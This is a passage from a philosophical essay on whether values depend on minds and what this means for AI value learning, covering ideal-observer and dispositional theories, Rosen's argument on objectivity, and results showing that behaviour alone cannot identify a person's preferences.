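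The main objection is that Firth needed moral opinions to draw up his list. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) notes that Firth considered adding love and compassion but decided against it. He thought they were valuable in a judge only because of the knowledge and disinterestedness closely related to them. Campbell's own observer is benevolent, properly informed and rational, and otherwise has the simplest psychology that these traits allow. Campbell says the two observers have almost nothing in common. Campbell's observer cares only about the welfare of conscious creatures, and the resulting theory is a form of utilitarianism. Someone who thinks promises or fairness matter in themselves will probably reject that observer for moral reasons.

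Firth has a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity. Moral opinions can guide someone writing a definition without appearing in it, just as people used their everyday idea of water to choose samples for chemists, although "H₂O" does not mention that idea. But this does not show that Firth's list is better than Campbell's, and deciding which idealisation is right is a separate, hard question. Campbell largely gives up trying to analyse what people already mean by moral words and, like Johnston, recommends a revised concept.

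Firth also describes the observer as "in other respects normal", but normal people differ in temperament. Two observers with every trait on the list might therefore disagree about whether justice should give way to mercy in some case. The definition gives a single answer only if all such observers would respond alike, and nobody can test that psychological prediction directly because no such observers exist.

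### Lewis's "we"

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) argues that something is a value if and only if we ourselves, rather than an imagined morally perfect person, would value it under ideal conditions. Lewis takes valuing something to mean desiring to desire it, so a drug addict can crave a drug without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that she pictures as completely as she can what it would be like for it to be so. For example, a tired woman may feel more like playing a video game than taking groceries to a friend who is hungry in bed. If she vividly imagined her friend's hunger and the relief the groceries would bring, she might well want to want to go, even while still reaching for the controller.

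Such a theory is appealing partly because it could solve what Michael Smith calls the moral problem. As he explains in Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a moral judgement seems both to express a belief and to be necessarily connected with a motive to act. But motives require desires, and no belief about the world seems to guarantee a desire. The connection is less mysterious if a value is something we would desire to desire under ideal conditions. The belief that the errand is valuable is then a belief about desires, including the believer's own. A woman who is convinced that she would want to want to go if she thought about it properly, but who still has no desire to go, is at odds with herself. Smith is unsure whether Lewis's version connects value with motivation as closely as he wants, but he agrees with the general approach.

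The theory's weak point is that it defines a value as something that would get a certain response from us, and people may not all respond alike. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this difficulty nonconvergence. If a value has to get the response from everybody, there may be no values at all. If it only has to get the response from some people, different things will be values for different people. Egan accepts a form of relativism on which the claim that something is a value can be true for one person and false for another. This position is consistent, but many people want claims about what is valuable to be true or false for everyone.

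Lewis acknowledged such problems. He called his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denied that a claim about value is true just because we believe it. People can be wrong because they have not imagined something fully. He also wrote that the theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort". He conceded that it leaves out part of what people expect of moral values, such as an authority over everyone that does not depend on what they want. He thought that nothing strictly meets that condition, but that we can speak loosely and call whatever comes closest a "value". In his view, the choice between the strict and the loose way of speaking was mainly a matter of temperament. That seems right if the dispute is only about a word, but it is harder to accept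 for anyone who has to decide what an AI system should pursue.

### What merits approval

Other philosophers, most famously John McDowell and David Wiggins, also tie value to responses but require that the response be appropriate. On these accounts, something is good if it *merits* approval, and a joke is funny if it merits amusement. In *Values and Secondary Qualities* (1985), McDowell agrees with the error theorist J. L. Mackie that ordinary evaluative thought appears to be sensitivity to aspects of the world. Defining value by merited approval fits that appearance, because a person who approves of something that does not merit approval has missed something. In Wentworth's imagined world, where nearly everybody enjoys torturing animals, torture would still not merit their approval, so these accounts would not count it as good.

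The standard complaint is that "merits" is itself evaluative. To say that the errand merits approval seems to mean that approval would be a good or correct response to it, so the account explains one evaluative notion with another. Yates replies that circular analyses in general need not be useless. An analysis can show how two concepts are connected without reducing either to the other. It is hard to explain what being funny is without mentioning amusement, and perhaps equally hard to explain amusement without mentioning the kinds of things people find funny.

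So the circle may be harmless in an account of what evaluative words mean, but it is more serious for the question of whether values depend on minds. Suppose we ask what settles whether the errand merits approval. If no response settles it, goodness does not depend on responses in the substantive sense, and a robust realist could accept the account. If some further response settles it, such as our approval of people who approve of errands like this, we can ask whether that approval is merited too, and so on without end. McDowell and Wiggins would probably refuse to choose, because they think neither the value nor the response comes first. This may be the most accurate description of how people learn to tell what is funny or cruel. But it leaves the accounts without an independent standard for judging when a whole community's responses are wrong, and the community would have to rely on the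 same sensibility that is in doubt.

### Whose responses count

Whether value is relative to the judge depends on what kind of expression replaces S in Johnston's schema. Words such as "us", "me" and "the speaker" refer to different people depending on who is talking, so if one of them replaces S, the truth of a value claim can vary with who makes it. If a name or a fixed description replaces S, everyone who uses the concept is talking about the same subject's responses.

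Elliot (1996), in *Facts About Natural Values*, accepts the relative version. If Jill says that wild nature has intrinsic value and Jack says that it does not, then on a simple theory of this sort each is reporting what they themselves value now. They are answering different questions, so they do not contradict each other, just as someone who said "It is raining now" yesterday does not contradict someone who says "It is not raining now" today. They can still be in conflict in practice, since Jill may want to save a forest that Jack wants to clear. They can also argue about it, because each can work through the implications of what the other already cares about.

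Firth's theory defines "good" by what an ideal observer would approve of, rather than what the speaker would. If Jill says that the forest is good and Jack denies it, they disagree about what the observer would approve of, and at most one of them is right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory on this ground, arguing that a theory can tie moral truth to a mind and still allow genuine disagreement.

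Fixing the judge removes relativity to the speaker, but it gives no reason to care what that judge approves of. Joyce's example of a fixed expression is "Julius Caesar". If good acts were those that Caesar would have approved of, Jack and Jill would have a genuine disagreement with one right answer, which they could ask historians to help settle. Few people would find that theory attractive, even though it makes the disagreement genuine.

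For a household assistant that learns from both Jack and Jill, the difference is practical. If "valuable" means valuable to the speaker, the assistant has two targets, and it could be entirely right about each of them without having any way to choose between them. If it means what an ideal observer would approve of, the assistant has one target, but what Jack and Jill approve of is evidence only to the extent that they resemble the observer. (Neither version implies that what Jack himself wants is relative to whoever interprets him, which is a separate issue.)

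### Goodness in a world without observers

Firth called his theory objectivist because it does not make all ethical statements "false by definition if there existed no experiencing subjects", past, present or future. This follows because something can have a disposition without ever showing it. A vase is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Likewise, it can be true that an ideal observer would approve of an act even if no ideal observer, or any other mind, ever exists.

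Elliot gets a similar result from the attitudes of actual people. He says that trilobites, which died out long before humans existed, had intrinsic value because he approves of their existence when he thinks about them now. He extends this to possible worlds in which no conscious creature ever evolves. Nobody in such a world can value its plants and microbes, but he values that world when he considers it from the actual one.

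On theories of this kind, values would still exist if there were no minds. They nevertheless depend on minds in a substantive way, because a response settles what is valuable. Joyce makes essentially this reply to Firth. He grants that response-dependent goodness can exist without minds, but points out that its *concept* still involves them, because nobody can explain what it is for something to be good without mentioning an observer's approval. In his view, Firth has only replaced "the ideal observer approves of it" with "the ideal observer *would* approve of it". A realist who objects to letting anyone's approval decide what is good will probably still object if the approval is hypothetical.

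Joyce seems to be right that Firth's criterion does not capture what realists want. Even if Caesar had never been born, it could still be true that he would have approved of an act, so goodness defined by his approval would also pass Firth's test for objectivity. Firth's theory still avoids much of what people fear when they hear that values depend on minds, because no actual person or majority can make cruelty good by approving of it.

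## Whether a fact that depends on minds can still be objective

Firth and Joyce disagree about whether goodness would be objective if an ideal observer's approval defined it, but both assume that some kinds of dependence on minds would make it less objective. Gideon Rosen doubted this in *Objectivity and Modern Idealism* (1994), arguing that facts about what people value, and even facts determined by people's responses, may be as objective as any others. If he is right, showing that goodness depends on our responses is not enough to show that it is less objective than the shape of a table.

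### What an anthropologist could find out

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce uses his example of the gold nugget and the thousand-dollar bill to reconstruct Rosen's argument. An anthropologist from another world might want to know whether the two were worth the same in the United States at noon on 1 January 2014. (Naming the date and place keeps the truth of the claim from varying with the speaker.) She would ask questions, read price lists and watch people trade, and she could get the answer wrong. The answer depends on human attitudes, but for her this only means she has to study humans to find it.

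Rosen worked the argument out in more detail for constitutional law. Dunaway, in *Realism and Objectivity*, discusses this version, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A law is constitutional if and only if the Supreme Court would judge it to be so after investigating. (Lawyers may object, but any property that depends on responses would serve as the example.)
2. It is an objective matter how the Court would judge. Rosen calls this "modal sociology", because it concerns what a group of animals would do if someone set them a problem. It is like the fact that a mouse would run away if it saw a cat.
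3. If we can simply read off the facts about constitutionality from objective facts, then they are objective too.
4. So it is an objective matter whether a law is constitutional.

The same reasoning applies to goodness on Johnston's schema. Suppose the tired woman's errand is good because well-informed, impartial people would approve of it. Whether they would approve is a psychological fact, so the errand's goodness is as objective as psychology is. Rosen found that every attempt he knew of to define the difference between objective and non-objective facts failed, and he concluded that there is "ultimately nothing in the neighborhood to discuss" (quoted in Joyce).

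The third premise is the doubtful one. Dunaway calls the general principle behind it Collapse and writes it as O(Φp) → O(p), where O means "it is objective that" and Φ is whatever feature is supposed to make p non-objective. If it is always objective whether something has that feature, Collapse implies that everything is objective, and calling something objective would not distinguish it from anything else.

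Dunaway shows that Collapse fails for some features. Suppose we call a subject non-objective when anyone who thinks about it carefully is bound to know the truth, as may be the case with humour. It could still be hard to know that humour is like this, so it could be an objective fact that humour is not objective. Dunaway argues that, on this definition, Collapse would imply that people who know something always know that they know it. But a woman can know that she is cold without knowing that she knows it.

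This refutes the general principle, but it is weaker against Rosen's own example. Rosen thought that the facts about constitutionality just *are* the facts about how the Court would rule, and it is hard to see how one fact could be both objective and not objective. Dunaway reaches a similar conclusion about ethics with a different argument. I might reason perfectly about whether you want an ice cream and still be wrong because you misled me, so facts about what people want are objective by the definition just given. Suppose it is also true that I ought to give you an ice cream if you want one. Then I can reason perfectly and still be wrong about what I ought to do, so ethical facts that depend on people's wants in this way are objective too.

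### Invention, explanation and attitudes

Joyce replies to Rosen that people can make discoveries about anything, including things that other people invented. Someone could discover that the pavlova comes from Australia and not New Zealand, even though a cook invented it. But some things can only be discovered, such as the chemical composition of Jupiter, which nobody invented. Joyce suggests we could call facts objective if it only makes sense to talk of discovering them, and non-objective if it also makes sense to talk of inventing them. He admits that this distinction may not be metaphysically interesting, but he thinks most metaethicists rely on it.

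Joyce's *Subjectivism and the anthropological perspective*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example based on Bishop Berkeley's belief that only minds and their ideas exist, so that a table is an idea. Suppose an angel in Berkeley's universe examines Fred's mind and finds that he is perceiving a table. The angel discovers this fact but does not make it true. Yet it would surely be a mistake to count the tables in a universe of pure ideas as objective. The example shows that a fact does not become fully objective just because an outsider could investigate it. But the angel discovers a fact about Fred, and Joyce gives no reason to think that *this* fact is less than objective.

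Joyce also considers a compromise in which dependence on minds is relative to a perspective. "Fred is in pain" would then be subjectively true from Fred's perspective and objectively true from ours. He finds this coherent but unattractive, because philosophers have traditionally taken this dependence to be absolute. For value learning, though, the relative notion is more useful, because a developer mainly needs to know whether the facts are independent of the system she is building to investigate them.

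Crispin Wright distinguishes objective from non-objective facts by what they explain. A door's rectangular shape explains why people think it is rectangular, but also the shape of its shadow and why there is no draught when it is shut. Wright says that such facts have a *wide cosmological role*. The funniness of a joke has a narrow one, because it seems to explain things only through people finding the joke funny. Rosen's argument does not undermine this distinction, since an anthropologist can study humour without giving funniness any further effects.

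Wright doubts that moral facts have a wide role, but facts about what people value probably do. The tired woman's sympathy for her sick friend could explain the bag of groceries on the friend's doorstep, even if nobody, including the woman, ever judges that she is sympathetic. It is much less clear that the *goodness* of the errand explains anything except through people thinking it is good. So by Wright's test, what people value looks as objective as the shape of a door, but what is good may not be.

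A robust realist will want to show that what is good is objective as well. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* gives a more exact definition of stance-independence. Roughly, a fact is stance-independent if someone could give a full metaphysical account of it without mentioning any attitudes. The price of gold doesn't meet this definition, even though an anthropologist could easily look it up, because a full account of it has to mention what people would accept in exchange. The definition gives realists and their opponents something definite to disagree about, which Rosen thought nobody had managed to provide.

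Cuneo argues that some moral facts pass the test because they are explained by essences, meaning what the things in question are. *The Source of Normativity* (Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau 2023) uses the same approach to explain the most fundamental normative facts, which other realists have treated as having no explanation. For example, cruelty might be wrong because of what cruelty and wrongness are, much as a triangle has three angles because of what a triangle is. But Firth could say that part of what it is for something to be wrong is that an ideal observer would disapprove of it. An explanation by essences therefore supports stance-independence only if there is a separate reason to think that the essences involve no attitudes.

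Taken literally, Cuneo's definition also excludes the fact that a woman values loyalty, because that fact is about her attitude. Cuneo is defending a claim about morality, so this is not an objection to that claim, but it shows that stance-independence is a stronger condition than many value learners need. No one else's opinion determines what the woman values, so a system that tries to learn her values can still be wrong about them.

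### Choosing which facts to look for

Even if facts about what people value are objective, someone has to decide to look for those facts. Dasgupta (2025), in *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)*, points out that we assess judgements for whether they use the right concepts as well as for whether they are true. In football, a striker is off-side, roughly, if she is closer to the opponents' goal than their second-last player when a teammate passes the ball to her. The players' positions settle whether she is off-side, whatever the referee thinks. But people invented the rule, and the 1866 version referred to the third-last player. A referee who applied that version today could say something true about where everyone was standing, but he would be using the wrong concept. It is wrong only because people now prefer a different game.

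So the truth of a judgement can be independent of us even though its concepts reflect our interests. "Electrons are negatively charged" seems objective in a further way, because electrons and charge look like categories that the world itself contains. Dasgupta argues that this further kind of objectivity would have to be normative, meaning that it involves a fact about how one *ought* to think. His argument uses the concept "grue", adapted from Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then.

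Suppose a community, the Gruesters, classifies things as grue where we classify them as green. If we say that green is a "natural" property and grue is not, the Gruesters can reply that grue has a matching property, "gratural", that green lacks. If we say that it is right to think in terms of natural properties, they can reply that it is "gright" to think in terms of gratural ones. Dasgupta concludes that only a basic normative fact, one that does not reduce to anything else, could make one way of classifying better than the other. He doubts that there are any such facts, so he also doubts that there is a way the world is in itself.

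This partly supports Rosen and partly opposes him. Rosen thought that the traditional idea of objectivity assumed a thinker outside nature, and that it lost its point once we saw ourselves as embodied minds. Dasgupta replies that the boundary between embodied thinkers and everything else could still be one of the world's own divisions. But he doubts that the world has any divisions of its own. If he is right, physics has the same problem as ethics, so his argument gives no special reason to think that values are less objective than electrons. He also accepts a thinner kind of objectivity, on which a judgement is objective if its truth depends on the world and not on us, given where we happen to draw the line between the two. That is enough for refereeing a football match, and it may also be enough for value learning, where developers can draw the line between the system and everything outside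 it.

Choosing a target for a value learner is a bit like choosing an off-side rule. More data about the tired woman will not settle whether the system should track her wants or the principles she endorses, so the developers have to decide. But their choice need not be arbitrary. Thompson (2025), in *Mind-Independence, Realism, and Reality*, suggests that some ways of dividing up the world could be better than others, partly because of our interests and what we are trying to explain. Endorsement might therefore be the better concept for a system that decides whether to remind the woman about her friend.

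The word "good" raises a similar problem. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that other communities could have used the word for a different property, and that no standard independent of everybody's attitudes determines whose use is better. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) endorses Timothy Williamson's response that both communities might still be stating mind-independent truths. That seems correct, because two groups can talk about different things without either thing depending on what they say. But a developer who told a system to pursue "the good" would still have to make sure that the system used the word for the intended property.

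### The argument that there is nothing to get right

People sometimes move quickly from the fact that values depend on minds to a sceptical conclusion about value learning:

1. Values depend on minds.
2. So value learning has no mind-independent target.
3. So there is nothing for a value learner to get right.

The first step is obvious only if "values" means what people value, so the argument can't then draw a conclusion about what is good.

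"Mind-independent" also changes its meaning between the second step and the third. If the target is what people value, the second step is true in the sense that the target depends on someone's mind. But the third step would follow only if the target depended on the learner's mind. Where a patient feels pain depends entirely on the patient's mind, and a doctor can still be wrong about it because that mind is not hers.

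Someone might reply that this only helps on the trivial reading, and that there is nothing to get right if people's responses settle what is good. Taylor's *Substantive Social Metaphysics* (2023) draws a distinction that helps here. Some inquiries are about minds, but nobody's beliefs determine the answer, as when philosophers ask whether thoughts are physical. In others, something that depends on minds, such as a norm or an institution, determines the answer. Taylor's example is whether there is oppression in a society. She argues that this second kind of inquiry is also legitimate, and that any view which limits legitimate inquiry to what is mind-independent will face counterexamples like this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) likewise treats the independence of moral facts from human thought as an extra commitment that only some accounts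 of realism include.

So the sceptical conclusion also does not follow if values depend on minds in a substantive way. If an act is good when informed and impartial people would approve of it, a system could wrongly predict that they would approve of a particular act.

### Learner-independence

The sceptical argument does succeed when the learner's own verdict settles the answer. Suppose Rosen's first premise about the Supreme Court is true. An anthropologist can investigate how the nine justices would vote. But if eight of them are certain to split evenly, the ninth cannot find out whether the law is constitutional by working out how the Court would rule, because the ruling depends on her own vote. Rosen's argument is convincing partly because his anthropologist comes from another world and has no vote.

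A target is *learner-independent* if it is fixed whatever the learning system itself believes or chooses. This is weaker than being mind-independent, since the target may depend on any number of other minds:

| Target | Whose attitudes it depends on | Learner-independent? |
|---|---|---|
| **What the tired woman wants this evening** | Her own | Yes, unless the system influences her |
| **The price of gold** | Those of buyers and sellers | Yes, unless the system trades enough to move the price |
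| **What an ideal observer would approve of** | Those of a hypothetical observer | Yes |
| **What is good, if robust realists are right** | Nobody's | Yes |
| **Whatever the system concludes is best** | The system's | No |

Learner-independence makes error possible. The household assistant that watched the tired woman choose her game on two evenings became 88% confident that she valued it more than the errand. Suppose she actually values it one unit less. According to the assistant's model, she would then pick the game by mistake about 27% of the time, and on two evenings in a row about 7% of the time. When this happens, the assistant is 88% confident of something false. This is a mistake because she valued the errand more and the assistant's calculation did not change that, whether or not the errand is better in any sense independent of human minds.

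But a value learner needs more than a learner-independent target. The target must also be one we want an AI system to pursue. The number of pigeons in Trafalgar Square is learner-independent, but we don't want a system to devote itself to counting them. There must also be a definite answer about what a person wants, and some philosophers deny that there is one until someone interprets her behaviour. Finally, the system needs evidence, and here Wright's distinction matters in practice, because facts with a wide role leave many traces. If the woman is sympathetic, this may show in what she buys, whom she phones and what keeps her awake. If goodness has only a narrow role, a system could detect it only through people's judgements about what is good, and would have little to check those judgements against.

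Another difficulty is that a system may influence the minds it is trying to learn about. If the assistant recommends a new game every evening, the woman may come to want what it predicted she would want. Its choices would then have made the prediction true, though its belief would not have done so directly, in the way the ninth justice's vote does. Developers could avoid the problem by defining the target as what she wanted before the system began to affect her, but they would then have to justify tying the target to her past self.

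### Human values as evolved psychology

In December 2025 Roger Dearnaley proposed a target that is unusually hard for a learner to influence. His essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* responds to coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Dearnaley objects that nobody can be sure whether this extrapolation would settle on an answer, or on only one. He wants a definition that comes from an established science and explains why people value what they do, and when and why they might be wrong.

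He finds it in evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour as a product of natural selection. He defines human values as the evolved adaptations that humans, as social animals, have about which outcomes they prefer. His examples of things people value include flowers, parks, temperatures around 75°F (24°C), truth, honesty and a limited amount of freedom. Some of these adaptations serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live in groups, such as accepting that most of this money belongs to other people.

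He compares an AI system to a beaver's dam to decide whose interests the system should serve. A dam has no evolutionary interests of its own and serves the family of beavers that built it. Humans live in much larger groups and have an evolved sense of fairness, so he concludes that their tools should serve every member of their society, which today means all of humanity.

Dearnaley takes the claim that values depend on minds in its trivial sense. He says he is making no claim about what is good in a moral realist's sense, and that when he writes "should" about morality he means only that humans tend to judge that way. His target is a fact about human psychology, so a system could be badly wrong about it. The fact is also strongly learner-independent, because a chatbot that can talk someone into wanting a new phone still cannot change how humans evolved. Dearnaley describes much of the field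 as plausible but untested stories, and expects that AI systems would nearly have to complete the science before they could finish learning human values.

One commenter objected that human values are not preferences that everybody can pursue without conflict, and that there is more evidence for their incoherence than for almost anything else about them. Dearnaley replied that his definition covers only what the great majority of people value because they share genetic adaptations. The definition gives no answer where people disagree, but it can include conditional values. If people who grow up in dangerous times consistently care more about social cohesion, and this turns out to be an adaptation, then "care more about cohesion if you grew up in danger" counts as a human value.

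The definition yields only a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it compares all of them. For example, the outcomes might be human extinction (E), a society that favours individual freedom (F) and one that favours cohesion (C). Shared human values rank F and C above E but may not rank F against C. This ordering is compatible with a utility function that assigns E = 0, F = 1 and C = 2, and with one that assigns E = 0, F = 2 and C = 1, but not with one that puts E highest. Dearnaley accepts that a great many utility functions are compatible with human values, and he thinks this leaves engineers with good design choices.

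The reply is consistent, but it leaves many choices without a right answer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and people agree only that extinction is the worst. This rules out nine-tenths of the 3,628,800 ways to rank them without ties, but it leaves 362,880. A system that has to choose between freedom and cohesion will pick one of these rankings, and by Dearnaley's standard it cannot be wrong. The reason is that the definition doesn't settle such questions, not that values depend on minds. The commenter similarly said that the good or the right should at least be something that allows you to make a decision.

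Restricting the definition to shared values also doesn't remove all the conflict. If everyone wants all the money in the vaults for themselves, they will fight because they share that desire. Dearnaley can appeal to the evolved compromises that restrain such desires, but the commenter suspected that evolution favoured compromise within a tribe rather than among eight billion strangers. The definition also leaves out values that people acquire in ways other than evolution. A man's commitment to veganism may matter more to him than flowers or the temperature, but it is not part of the target unless it expresses some shared adaptation.

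Another problem, which Dearnaley himself raises, is that some evolved values no longer suit modern conditions. Humans evolved to like sugar and fat, and many now become ill from eating too much of them. An AI system that had learned human values perfectly would still have to choose between respecting this liking and respecting the tastes people would have if they had evolved for the modern world. Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle the question. He suggests that people ask the system to discuss with them what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were "more evolved", though perhaps only up to a point. This brings back much of the extrapolation he had hoped to replace.

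## Whether what a person values depends on who interprets them

Dearnaley's definition assumes that people want certain things and that an advanced enough science could find out what they are. Some philosophers and alignment researchers doubt that there is always such a fact, even about one person on one evening. With a different model of how the tired woman's values lead to her choices, the household assistant would read different values into the same choices. If nothing about her makes one of these models correct, her values are *interpreter-relative*, meaning that there is no answer to what she values until somebody chooses how to model her. Onlookers would then help to settle what she values, which would make her values a little more like money and a little less like pain. (When Jack and Jill disagreed about the forest, the question was whose approval counts. Here it is what a given person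 approves of in the first place.)

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, asked how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl, and the meanings of his words, if we knew everything about him as a physical system but nothing about his mind. This knowledge includes the mass and charge of every particle in Karl's body, his physical history, and which facts about him depend on which others. Donald Davidson, who had named the problem a year earlier, allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not a unique being. Facts about other humans may therefore help to determine what Karl wants.

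W. V. Quine and Davidson thought that even all this evidence would not lead to a single answer. On their view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, there can never be one uniquely correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

Davidson and Daniel Dennett were both *interpretationists*. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, they held that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that others can suitably interpret as rational in light of them. On this view, Karl has no desires beyond those in the best interpretation of him. Dennett developed the idea in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He argued that a pattern in data is real if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing every item, whether or not anyone has noticed it. But he accepted that two interpreters could find different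 patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own errors, and that no deeper fact would make one of them right.

John Searle disagreed. He called a feature *observer-relative* if it exists only because of people's attitudes. Whether an object is a screwdriver depends on the people who make and use it, but its mass does not. Searle thought that desires, like mass, are not observer-relative. Calling a dry lawn thirsty is only a way of talking, but a thirsty man wants water however anyone describes him. Searle's view is closer to common sense, and it avoids a regress. If Karl's desires depended on an interpreter's attitudes, the interpreter's attitudes would presumably depend on another interpreter. Dennett can reply that the patterns exist even if no one sees them, but he still has to accept that there may be more than one.

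### One choice and three sets of wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem mathematically. They treat behaviour as the output of a *planner* applied to a *reward function*. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants to take it. The planner p turns these numbers into a *policy* π, which specifies what she does in every situation, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all her skill, laziness and bias. An observer who knows only π has to work out both p and R.

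Suppose the tired woman always chooses her video game over the errand for her sick friend. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for the game | Reward for the errand | Her choice | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational**, picks the higher number | 1 | 0 | Game | Let her play |
| **Anti-rational**, picks the lower number | −1 | 0 | Game | Take the controller away |
| **Indifferent**, picks the game whatever the numbers are | 0 | 0 | Game | It makes no difference to her |

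These explanations agree about every evening, past and future, so watching her for longer cannot help.

Assuming that her choices are noisy does not help either. After two evenings of gaming, the household assistant was 88% confident that she valued the game more, but that confidence depended entirely on its assumption about the planner, namely that she picks the option she values more 73% of the time. Suppose it had thought it equally likely that she picks the option she values *less* 73% of the time. A rational woman who prefers the game and an anti-rational woman who prefers the errand would then fit the two evenings equally well, and each hypothesis would end up at 44%. The other two, a rational woman who prefers the errand and an anti-rational one who prefers the game, would end up at 6% each. The probability that she values the game more would therefore be 44% + 6% = 50%, the same as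 before the two evenings, and it would still be 50% after a thousand.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, some reward function it can't rule out makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible. If the worst possible mistake loses 100 points, no strategy can guarantee losing fewer than 50.

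They describe their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra assumptions. The comparison is a little misleading, because the woman's desire to play is as much a fact about her as her picking up the controller. The theorem shows that facts about her behaviour do not determine facts about what she wants.

### Why preferring simpler hypotheses does not help

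Scientists always have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple hypotheses does not solve the problem. They measure how complex a planner and reward function are by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

A program that specifies a planner and a reward function can be made to produce the policy by adding one short step that runs the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But given the policy, a programmer can construct a silly pair with only a few more lines. She can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward. She can also reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner choose the lowest, or write a planner that ignores rewards and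 follows the policy. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair could be.

Even if we had the right pair of planner and reward function, two minus signs would turn it into its opposite, an anti-rational planner with the negated reward function. Suppose the right pair takes 10,000 bits to describe and the minus signs add four. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so it would make the right pair 16 times as likely as its opposite. But in a programming language where picking the lowest number is the basic operation, the opposite pair could be shorter. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing the person would not change the odds.

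Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also conjecture that the right pair is *more* complex than the silly ones, arguing that it has to contain a lot of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to specify how much of each price was bias. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person, so the behaviour doesn't seem to contain this information. If the right pair took a hundred more bits to specify than the silly ones, the simplicity prior would make it about 10³⁰ times less probable.

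The conjecture is less secure than the theorem. The shortest description of everything a woman does in her life might well start with what she wants and how she thinks, and derive her actions from those. The right pair would then be about as simple as the silly ones. But the opposite pair would be about as simple too, so simplicity still wouldn't single out the right one.

People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share *normative assumptions*, not learned from observation, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A value learner would need some of these assumptions too.

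### What stays hidden when the planner is known

Some ambiguity about what a person values remains even if we know exactly how they plan. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions we could not tell apart even with infinite data.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the woman walks from home to a shop and on to her friend's house. One reward function gives her 10 for reaching the friend. Another gives her 4 for reaching the shop, 6 for going on to the friend and −4 for turning back home. Every trip that ends at home or at the friend's house earns the same total under both, so she would behave the same way (ignoring any discount for delay). This is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and removes it on leaving. According to *A Lecture Note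 on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavioural data cannot resolve this ambiguity, however rich they are. A system can plan her route without resolving it, but anyone who wants to know whether she likes the shop for its own sake needs to resolve it.

Other ambiguities are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose the friend is awake half the time when the woman arrives. If seeing her friend eat is worth 10 to the woman and finding her asleep is worth 0, a visit is worth 5 on average. If the woman would secretly rather drop off the bag unseen, the values might be 0 and 10, which also average 5. She makes the same visits either way. Now the household assistant offers to phone ahead, so that she goes only when her friend is awake. A visit is then worth 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards can depend on how an action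 turns out, a learned reward function can be wrong by any amount in situations where a new environment behaves differently from the old one. This matters for any assistant whose help changes the situations it learned from.

A person's mistakes can reveal how much more she values one option than another. In the Bradley–Terry model, she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so her error rate shows the size of the difference. If she never made a mistake, her choices would reveal only how she ranks the options. But Skalse and colleagues note that this inference depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise, and nobody has a fully accurate model of human error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think nobody realistically ever will. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future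 at a constant rate, although much evidence suggests they don't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

Results from 2026 extend the problem to people who are still learning or who misread their experiences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone trying out films to discover what she likes. An observer that assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero can learn at most which film she likes best. To learn how much she likes the others, it has to assume more, for example that her estimates become accurate over time and that her mistakes around them follow a particular pattern.

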